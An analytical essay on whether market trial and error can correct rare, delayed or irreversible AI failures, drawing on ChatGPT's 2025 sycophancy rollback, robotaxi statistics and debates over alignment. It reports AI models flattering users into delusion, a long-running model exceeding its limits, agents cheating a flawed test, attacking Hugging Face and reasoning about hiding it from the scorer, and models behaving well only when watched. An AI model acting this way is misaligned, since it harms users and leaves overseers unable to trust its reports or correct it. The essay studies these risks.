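# Whether commercial feedback can correct rare, delayed or irreversible AI failures

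## How commercial feedback corrects a product, and what it needs

Most products become safer through trial and error, in which a company releases a product and corrects the failures that follow. These corrections come from a commercial feedback loop: people notice a failure, trace it to its cause and make it costly to the firm, which fixes the product to avoid losing money to unhappy customers, bad press or lawsuits. Trial and error has worked well for kettles and office software, and AI companies use it too. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists a version of it among its principles as "iterative deployment", releasing AI systems in steps so that experience with each one guides the safeguards of the next.

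Whether commercial feedback can correct AI systems as it corrected kettles depends on how they fail. A chatbot that invents train times will annoy thousands of people within hours, and its maker will hear about it. The maker learns much less from a system that goes badly wrong once in many millions of uses. The same is true if the damage takes ten years to show or falls on people who never used the system. If nobody can undo the damage, the feedback may come too late to help.

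The loop has six steps:

1. A failure occurs.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone traces it to the product.
4. The failure costs something to the party able to change the product.
5. That party makes a fix and checks that it works.
6. The fix arrives before the damage is too great.

A fault can persist if any step fails. For example, a diner who falls ill may notice the failure but blame the wrong restaurant, so the one at fault neither learns of the problem nor loses business.

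All six steps held in the 1982 Tylenol case, in which seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reports that Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5%, then climbed back to 24% after the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, switched to tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons for free Tylenol. The deaths were conspicuous, the link to the capsules was clear, and the company that lost the sales also chose the packaging. Still, the correction began only after the deaths. Trial and error protects the customers who come after the first victims, so the sixth step is always a matter of degree.

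### The channels

The most direct commercial feedback comes from complaints and lost customers, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. According to the Flossbach von Storch Research Institute's (2023) summary of his argument, exit works best when a firm has both alert and inert customers. The alert ones signal the defect by leaving early, and the inert ones give the firm time to recover by staying.

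Software firms also have their own usage data. Within hours of a release, a developer can count crashes, ratings and returning users without waiting for anyone to write in. This data covers only what the developer has chosen to record.

People who have not suffered a failure can learn of it through a product's reputation. Sales of Odwalla's juices fell by 90% in 1996 after contaminated juice killed one person and made about sixty others ill, according to Polinsky and Shavell. They also report that Audi's American sales dropped by 69% in the late 1980s after reports of cars accelerating on their own, which a government study later attributed to the drivers. Buyers act on what they believe about a product, so when a failure is wrongly traced to it, an innocent firm can lose as much as a guilty one.

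Lawsuits make a firm pay for harm it has caused, and the publicity around a trial can alert buyers and regulators who had missed the problem. But Polinsky and Shavell think lawsuits add little safety for widely sold products, which buyers and regulators already watch. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky attacked that view, and Polinsky and Shavell defended it in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

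Insurers can charge a dangerous firm more or refuse to cover it, so the risk of a failure can cost the firm money before any failure happens. Investors can withhold money from a firm whose failures threaten its earnings, but they can also press for faster growth, which discourages caution.

### Markets, bug fixes and regulation

Three different processes can repair a product, and it is easy to credit one with the work of another.

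Markets correct a product through what buyers will pay for it. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so the manufacturer will fit it even without a law or the threat of a lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell warn that buyers who do not know about the risk will not pay to avoid it. They expect a weak response from buyers where losses are small or infrequent, hard to trace to the product, concealed, or delayed by many years. They also expect market pressure to be weaker for obscure products, because a fault in a space heater from a local workshop is less likely to make the news than a fault in a popular car.

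Correction by the developer can be much simpler. An engineer sees an error in a log and repairs it, perhaps before any customer has complained. The motive may be partly fear of lost sales or professional pride, and nobody needs to work out what the bug would have cost. This kind of repair does not need a strong penalty at step four, but it still needs steps two and three, because someone has to notice and locate a fault before an engineer can repair it.

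Regulators can require a precaution whether or not buyers would pay for it, sometimes before the first sale, as with clinical trials for medicines. Regulation and commercial feedback can also lead to the same precaution. Carmakers were fitting electronic stability control, which reduces skidding, ahead of an American requirement due in 2012, apparently because customers wanted it. The distinction still matters for AI, because a record of quick bug fixes is good evidence that developers repair faults they can see and want to repair, but weaker evidence that market pressure would make them repair a fault their customers enjoy.

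### The flattering chatbot of April 2025

OpenAI faced a similar situation in the spring of 2025. ChatGPT's default language model was then GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated five times in major ways in under a year. The last update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the failure to training. The company first trains a model on examples of ideal replies, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.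 OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company had several chances to notice the problem before release. Its standard evaluations, which use sets of prompts to test a model's abilities and conduct, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talked to the model at length to judge its manner, reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

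The newspaper investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the version under test, known inside the company as HH, won the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it every day. It also reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel specifically about sycophancy. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and worried more about tone and style. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but in both, people inside the company had doubts before the launch and the company gave more weight to the metrics.

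After the release, user feedback led to a correction within days. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

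The cause was also easy to trace, because the behaviour had changed just after an update and OpenAI had a list of what had gone into it. Staff met on the Monday, reviewed the update's components and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

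The cost at step four is less clear. The episode embarrassed OpenAI publicly, and the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about it. But neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a loss of users, and the A/B test had pointed towards more frequent use. OpenAI seems to have corrected the flattery mostly because the fault was visible and drew ridicule, without needing a fall in sales comparable to Tylenol's.

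OpenAI could roll back the update quickly in large part because ChatGPT runs on its servers and the old version was still available. One decision changed the model for some 500 million weekly users, whereas a carmaker would have had to recall its cars one by one. Reversing the update did not necessarily reverse its effects. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and a rollback cannot undo what a person has already done on such advice.

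### Approval as a cause of the failure

User feedback helped cause the flattery as well as correct it. Thumbs-up ratings during training pushed the model towards agreeable replies, and the company released it because test users preferred it. Complaints from other users then led the company to withdraw it.

The feedback probably conflicted because it measured different things. Users rate a single reply as they read it, when praise is pleasant, whereas the people who posted screenshots were judging a pattern of praise, which looked absurd. OpenAI likewise admitted that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. More generally, a firm that trains its product on approval tends to remove the failures that users dislike and keep the ones they like. If users had enjoyed the flattery and had no occasion to laugh at it, the same data would have counted as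 a success.

The fix at step five was also only partial. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a late-March version known as GG, one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG had not passed a launch test for sycophancy either, because OpenAI's process did not yet include one. The company promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that some outside experts saw no easy fix for an AI that is too eager to please.

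The rollback did not end a less common harm that was harder to see than the flattery. In March, a month before the update, Altman and other executives had begun to receive puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries eventually found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These case reports cannot establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, but they do show that the harm was mostly absent from the company's data.

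OpenAI began to measure the rarer problem later in the year. It estimated from a statistical sample that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people, though many of them may have been ill for unrelated reasons. In August 2025 the company released a new default model, GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. It retired GPT-4o only in February 2026, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). OpenAI had corrected the obvious fault five days after the faulty version began rolling out, but work on the rarer one took most of a year.

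Even then the repair was incomplete. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chatbots, found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, but still found substantial levels of harmful behaviour in updated models. It also found that results from the programming interface (API), which automated tests usually use, differed markedly from results in the chat window that ordinary people use. A developer could therefore test a fix through the API and wrongly conclude that it works for customers.

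Some commercial pressure worked against caution. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Legal feedback on the April 2025 update was only beginning almost eighteen months after the rollback. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their complaints cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and build dependency. No court has yet tested these allegations.

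### Four properties that break the loop

The flattery was about as easy to correct through commercial feedback as a failure can be, because it was frequent, appeared quickly, was visible to the customers themselves, and could be reversed in the product. Four properties of failures remove these advantages, and each most affects a different step of the feedback loop.

- A rare failure has a low probability per use or per year, so that few people or none meet it early on; this threatens step two, noticing.
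- A delayed failure has a long latency, the time between the act that causes a harm and the moment anyone can see and trace it; this threatens step three, tracing.
- Third-party harm falls on people or organisations that neither bought nor used the product and so have no custom to withdraw; this threatens step four, the cost to the firm.
- An irreversible failure does damage that nobody can undo at any cost available afterwards; this threatens step six, a fix in time.

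The properties vary independently. An oil spill can ruin fishermen who never bought anything from the oil company, yet people can see it at once and usually know whose oil it is. A side effect of a medicine may be common among patients and still take twenty years to appear.

They can also combine. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports on a California lawsuit over GPT-4o in which, if the complaint is accurate, three of them occurred together. Few users develop delusions like this user's, his grew over months of conversation, and the harm fell on his former partner. He produced false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She says she filed an abuse report with OpenAI in November 2025, and that the company called it serious and promised to investigate, but she heard nothing further.

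## The argument that trial and error will be enough

Product failures are an expected part of trial and error, so cases like the stalking lawsuit do not refute it. People who expect it to work for AI claim that developers can learn from failures faster than the failures get worse.

The strongest version of their argument is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a complicated machine will go wrong, and those who try often prepare for the wrong dangers. The real faults appear when people use it. Most of these faults also make the product worse at its job, so the developer has a commercial reason to remove them. A customer who wants working code, for example, has no use for an assistant that does something else. AI companies release new models every few months, so they get many rounds of practice, each with a system similar to the one they have just repaired. If governments forbade every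 release until someone had proved the system safe, developers would lose the experience that could have made it safe, and the public would go without the benefits in the meantime.

The argument compares trial and error with the alternatives, so it can allow for a good deal of harm along the way. It still needs six premises:

1. Failures show themselves, so that someone notices them.
2. People can trace them to their source.
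3. They hurt those who can fix them, or at least cost them something.
4. A fix removes the cause of the failure and not just the symptom.
5. The next system resembles the last, so that old lessons still apply.
6. No single failure is fatal, so that there is always another round.

In most industries, people usually leave premises four and five unstated because they seem obvious. A carmaker can test whether a new brake hose leaks, and next year's cars will still have brakes. People disagree about whether either premise holds for AI.

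### The danger of forbidding trials

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error, which accepts small dangers in order to avoid or lessen big ones, with "trial without error", the rule that nobody may introduce a technology before solving the problems it will create. People discover many of those problems only by trying the technology, so in practice the rule keeps them from trying it.

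Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book, describes Wildavsky's preferred society as one in which very many people make small forays into the unknown. Some come to harm, and the rest learn where the hazard lies before committing to a response. Wildavsky called the capacity to absorb such harm and recover "resilience", and contrasted it with "anticipation", the attempt to predict and avoid dangers.

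Anticipation can also backfire. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead manufacturers to replace it with a less well understood one. He also thought that regulators who mandate the practices they currently consider safest stop anyone from finding safer ones. He trusted competitive markets to do better. *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety* (Rothenberg, 1993), which criticises Wildavsky's book, summarises it as arguing that uncertainty is so pervasive and the economy so complex that repairing damage through markets is better than trying to prevent it by regulation.

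Wildavsky (1979) defended an earlier version of this view in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written on 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He thought the accident had not invalidated his thesis that taking no risk is the highest risk of all, and wrote that accidents suggest that risk is part of life.

That is a fair answer to anyone who expected no accidents. But the case for small forays depends on their being small, and Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, so he did not claim that premise six holds for every technology. Anyone who applies his argument to AI has to show separately that AI's errors will be survivable.

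### Learning from the current system

OpenAI applies similar reasoning to AI. It expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for the very capable AI it aims to build, to arrive through a series of steadily more useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and so, in the company's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives the public time to adapt. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. In that "discontinuous world", developers could learn little about the dangerous system from earlier ones, and could only practise by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse.

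This argument adds a theory to premise five, but OpenAI qualifies it. In the same document, OpenAI warns against assuming "alignment by default", where alignment means that an AI system acts as its developers and users intend. It describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. It also foresees systems whose risks outweigh their benefits, and says it might test these only in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users.

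The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), is less cautious. He likens alignment to aviation safety, which he says has no grand theory of why aircraft crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections, and that kind of crash stops. Engineers also test, build in redundancy and watch for deviations, so they do not have to wait for a crash. They would use the same methods on a newly invented flying saucer, and Decker sees little point in theorising about saucer crashes beforehand. As an example, he cites people writing about AI in the 2000s, who correctly identified the basic problem, an AI that does things people do not want, but imagined a discrete program and did not anticipate machine learning.

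Decker was arguing against *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability, use the AI to research alignment and only then proceed. He thinks alignment research consists of patching particular bugs, which requires working with real systems, and that a pause would let less careful companies catch up. A commenter replied that researchers would still be working with existing, capable systems during the pause, and that the proposal asks all projects to slow down together. If so, both sides want to learn from real systems, but they disagree about whether developers should keep making them more powerful in the meantime.

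Decker also expects few nasty surprises, because developers train AI to accomplish the goals they want, and he sees no categorical difference between an instruction to write some code and an instruction not to kill everyone. In his view, an aligned AI is simply a capable one. If so, commercial feedback would be very powerful, since every customer who demanded a better product would also be demanding a safer one. The flattering model that OpenAI released in April 2025 is a small counterexample, because test users came back to it more often, yet OpenAI soon had to withdraw it. Decker's remaining fear is that people will direct AI to do terrible things. Fixing the product would not help much in that case, because the AI would already be doing what its users told it to do.

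### Where the optimists expect markets to fail

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a more qualified version of this argument in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They think companies that build or use AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and that market forces will often give those companies enough reason to do so, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They want safety regulation to fill the gaps. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan called safety "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions".

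Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution and the best safety outcomes, pulled ahead. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause these failures. That seems likely, but in Cruise's case a regulator imposed the decisive penalty, so the example supports their combination of markets and regulation better than markets alone.

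Companies may also learn less from one another's accidents than the example suggests. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026) finds robotaxis repeating a dangerous manoeuvre from a disastrous Cruise accident, in which the car kept moving after a collision. A Waymo, for instance, hit a metal barrier, pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping. Cruise had suffered heavily for its accident, but that alone did not fix its competitors' cars. Bauranov wants the industry to share lessons as airlines do.

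Narayanan and Kapoor say markets fail to keep products safe when people other than the company bear the harm, or when consumers find it hard to judge how safe a product is. Their Knight Institute essay lists American industries where this led to races to the bottom, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and credits regulation with ending them. They use social media as a warning for AI. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute which social ills come from recommendation algorithms, so social media companies face little pressure to change them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, which implies that premise two will hold for only some products.

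They also consider a company so large that if it failed, "it might take down civilization with it". An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device, for example, could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They propose preventing such concentration of power and building society's ability to withstand shocks. Like Wildavsky, they call this resilience, but they do not expect markets to provide it unaided. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026), opposes broad restrictions on what AI companies may release. But it also says that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences against cyberattack will be at real risk unless governments and others invest in protecting them.

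### A failure that OpenAI caught early

The optimists' best recent evidence is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI had designed a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company then allowed limited internal use under monitoring, during which the model acted outside its limits in ways that the existing tests had not captured.

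OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures it had observed into new tests, and found that better results on these tests correlated with safer behaviour in later use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, trained the model to remember them, and reported that the model then stayed aligned for longer. It made it easier for users to see what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session, because a series of actions can have an unacceptable result even if each one looks harmless. The monitor can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

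Before restoring limited access to the model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

Most of the premises held here, on a small scale. Staff saw the failures, found at least one cause and had time to act on it. The work on memory is good evidence for premise four in particular, because it addressed a cause of the misbehaviour. The monitor, by contrast, can stop an unwanted action but may leave the model just as likely to try again.

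This evidence is limited because OpenAI judged its own repair and gave no figures for the replay. The case also provides little evidence about commercial pressure, since people inside the company met the failures first and OpenAI could withdraw the model without disappointing customers. It shows the value of a small, closely watched trial, but a company that feared falling behind its competitors might make its trials larger or watch them less closely.

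### Fixes that hide the problem

Developers often correct a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its outputs supply the reward. Some alignment researchers argue that this method removes the failures people can see and makes the rest harder to find. They compare it to paying programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a software executive's dashboard. The programmers can do this by repairing faults or by making the software fail silently. If they make it fail silently, the dashboard improves but customers keep encountering the same faults, and over time probably more of them.

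Training can have this effect even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. Suppose the judges reliably spot rude answers but seldom check references. Training will then remove the rudeness and leave the false references, and it may favour a false reference that makes an answer look well researched. The developer sees fewer bad answers and has less reason to keep looking for problems.

Testers can also miss a danger because they never think to ask about it. In another of these researchers' examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator for people's garages. The generator works perfectly, and its owner shares the plans. Nobody has asked whether the same design would make an easy bomb, so neither the tests nor satisfied customers reveal the problem. This can happen without the AI lying, since it would have answered the question if asked.

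Other researchers object that this argument treats trial and error as something that either works or fails. Human feedback repairs some faults and hides others. If safety is a matter of degree, feedback improves it somewhat, and the question is whether it improves it enough. Early practice can also help indirectly, because finding a failure may lead developers to a better method later.

The pessimists argue that companies will train away visible faults without help from safety researchers, because customers complain and engineers file bug reports. Extra work on human feedback would change the outcome only if this ordinary correction fell slightly short of what safety required, and they think that would be an odd coincidence. They expect the remaining danger to come from faults that trial and error handles badly. Their critics think extra work could matter in a much wider range of cases, including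 those where a method will work only because someone studied it years ahead, and the two sides did not resolve this disagreement.

The objection about degrees seems right, and OpenAI's repair of its long-running model fits it well. But a developer needs to know how far up the scale it has moved, and it may not be able to tell from its own failure reports. The number of failures it sees is the number that occur multiplied by the share it detects. Suppose a model fails 1,000 times a month and the developer detects 10% of the failures, which gives 100 reports. After retraining, the reports drop to 10. The same drop could mean that the model now fails 100 times a month and the developer still detects 10%, or that the model still fails 1,000 times and the developer now detects only 1%.

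To tell these cases apart, the developer needs a separate estimate of the share of failures it detects. It can plant known failures among the records and count how many its monitors find. OpenAI's replay was a rough check of this kind, for types of misbehaviour the company had already seen. A monitor that catches those may still miss a new type.

### Systems that can respond to correction

Scott Alexander's reply to Decker on the blog Astral Codex Ten depends on a difference between aircraft faults and AI failures. A system that pursues goals may respond to correction by avoiding detection. Aircraft inspectors may miss many faults, but metal fatigue does not move to a part of the engine that they ignore.

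Alexander compares training to punishing a child who steals cookies. The child may learn that stealing is wrong, may only become afraid of punishment, or may learn to steal when nobody is looking. In each case, the child takes fewer cookies in front of their parents. Training likewise makes a model do something less often, but nobody knows in detail which of these lessons the model learns. The incentives can make the worst one more likely. Developers reward models for passing tests, some of which have turned out to be impossible to pass honestly, and penalise cheating when they catch it, so a model earns the most reward by cheating without getting caught.

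Alexander's evidence is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents cooperated to cheat on a flawed test, attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the process, and reasoned about how to hide the cheating from the program that scored them. The agents had already gone through ordinary alignment training, including training to be honest. It is hard to find anything similar in the history of aircraft. But Alexander notes that the agents took few steps to hide their actions from people and seemed almost uninterested in them. The incident is therefore good evidence that AI systems can try to evade a particular check, but weaker evidence that correction has taught them to hide from their developers.

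Alexander weakens his case further in a footnote. Some research suggests that misbehaviour learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not immediately spread beyond similar settings. In this kind of training, a program checks whether the model has solved a task, such as a coding problem. A model that learned to cheat on such tasks might therefore still behave well as an office assistant. AI companies also seem determined to remove impossible questions from their tests. Alexander accepts that this makes the incident slightly weaker evidence. He worries less about one badly built test than about training as a whole pushing models towards goals that nobody intended, even when developers run it competently.

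This concession helps the optimists on premise four, since a fault that stays in one setting is easier to isolate and repair. It helps them less on premise five, because if bad habits do not spread readily between settings, good habits may not either. Developers cannot assume that a model trained to be honest in short conversations will stay honest through a month of unsupervised work.

### Whether old lessons apply to stronger systems

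The Astral Codex Ten post opens with a thought experiment about this problem. Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons put him to work as a clerk. They beat him for mistakes, and harder for trying to escape, until he stops trying. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, each stronger than a demon. When he asks whether they are worried about a revolt, they reply that beatings have worked so far and that they will beat any copies that cause new problems.

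All the demons' evidence that beatings work comes from a captive who could not have won. The copies resemble him in every way except strength, and he obeyed because he was weaker than the demons. Two AI systems could likewise be very similar in design and training but differ in whether their developers can stop them. Alexander places AI somewhere between aircraft and people. He does not claim that it will behave like a resentful prisoner, but he thinks nobody can yet be certain that it will lack any particular human motive.

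In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, a robot that broke traffic laws because it had been told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would soon be taken out of use. They acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it had gained enough power to misbehave. They call such deception an engineering problem, which developers should address in training and throughout use, and say developers can detect it by examining the inside of a model and using other AI systems to help. They also doubt that anyone will let AI systems make high-stakes decisions without human supervision.

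Gradual promotion will certainly catch clumsy systems like the robot. But if a system behaves well only under observation, its record of promotions does not show what it would do unobserved. Catching such a system then depends entirely on the detection tools. Decker hopes that AI systems will watch one another, much as a dictatorship might watch citizens whose inner motives it could read. One of his readers objected that researchers cannot yet read a model's motives with confidence, that the monitors may be less capable than the systems they watch, and that a company could save money by skipping the monitoring. Better research might meet the first two objections, but it would not remove the third, which is about incentives.

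OpenAI's existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and they missed failures that appeared when its long-running model kept going. In this respect, the new system did not resemble the previous one. OpenAI discovered the failures with little harm because few people were using the model and the company was monitoring it. Such limited, monitored use would not have revealed a change in behaviour that appeared only at large scale, or only when a system had real power to resist correction.

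Another of Decker's readers suggested that optimists and pessimists both expect future AI to be much like current AI, only smarter, but disagree about what current AI is like. Optimists think it already does what users want and avoids actions it can predict users would object to. Pessimists think it often satisfies only the letter of a request, or the check someone has placed on it. If the pessimists are right about today's models, premise five gives no reassurance, because a similar successor would have the same faults and more ability to act on them.

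## How much use it takes to see a rare failure

OpenAI caught its long-running model misbehaving in a small trial because the misbehaviour was common enough to appear there. A rarer fault might have taken a thousand times as much use to find, and some faults would have stayed hidden however many people joined the trial, because whether more use exposes a failure depends on why it is rare.

Some failures are rare per use. Each task has a small chance of going wrong, so ten times as many tasks produce about ten times as many failures. Other failures are rare per year because they need conditions that seldom arise, such as a banking panic or a war, and heavier use of the product does not make those conditions arise sooner.

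### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, so n uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure in n uses is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

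If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per use, a test of 1,000 uses has only a 0.1% chance of producing it. A million uses produce one failure on average, but the chance of seeing at least one is 63%, because some runs of a million contain two or more failures and others contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers in a footnote but treats the average number of failures and the chance of at least one as equal, which is a good approximation only when both are small.

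*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in public use process billions a day.

Developers often face the reverse problem. They have seen n uses without a failure and want to know how high p could still be. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

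(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean uses, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3 in 1,000, so the tester still cannot rule out an average of one failure in every 333 uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tester cannot conclude that from the clean run.

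The same arithmetic applies to repairs. After fixing a fault that used to appear once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million uses without a recurrence to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with similar caution built in. It learns from users' reports of mistakes by a guardrail, the software that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. These reports are few and sometimes wrong. A new rule that has been right once has the same perfect score as one that has been right a hundred times, so LiSA relies on a cautious lower estimate of each broad rule's accuracy. With a 5% cut-off, that estimate would be 22% after one success and 97% after a hundred.

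### Self-driving miles

Road deaths show how quickly the required amount of use grows. Traffic accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than human drivers'. That distance is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive billions of miles, which would take several centuries.

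Less serious accidents are easier to study because they happen more often. People reported about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same calculation the fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months.

The published record of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, follows this pattern. By the end of September 2025, its data covered 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it publishes the underlying crash data, and human drivers have such crashes often enough that a difference this large is convincing.

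The record is much less informative about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet could easily have had none, or three. By that date, two fatal crashes had involved Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another car. The Waymo doesn't seem to have caused either crash, but the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

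Waymo's fleet has grown quickly since then, and its total may well have passed 275 million miles by late 2026. That distance would no longer meet Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires a record without deaths. With two deaths, the 95% upper bound on the death rate rises from about 3/n to about 6.3/n, and the distance needed for that bound to match the human rate rises to nearly 580 million miles. Waymo has good evidence that its cars prevent serious injuries. It is reasonable to expect that they prevent deaths too, but only if injuries and deaths have similar causes.

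### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software whose failures can kill people. Airliner designers commonly aim for at most one catastrophic failure of a critical system per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that testing could not measure failure rates this low.

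Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer starts with no particular view of the failure rate, a program that has run for a time t without failing has a probability of about t/(t + s) of running for a further time s without failing. A year without failure therefore gives even odds of another such year, and is far too little evidence for high confidence in a billion hours. Other evidence, such as a careful design process or a good record with similar products, can raise the odds, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it could not raise them enough. Aviation has therefore had to rely on much more than testing, including accident investigation and reports of near misses.

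Every change to the program makes the problem worse, because a repair can introduce a new fault. A cautious assessor has to treat the repaired program as a new one and start counting its use from zero. Waymo's millions of miles, for example, come from many versions of its software.

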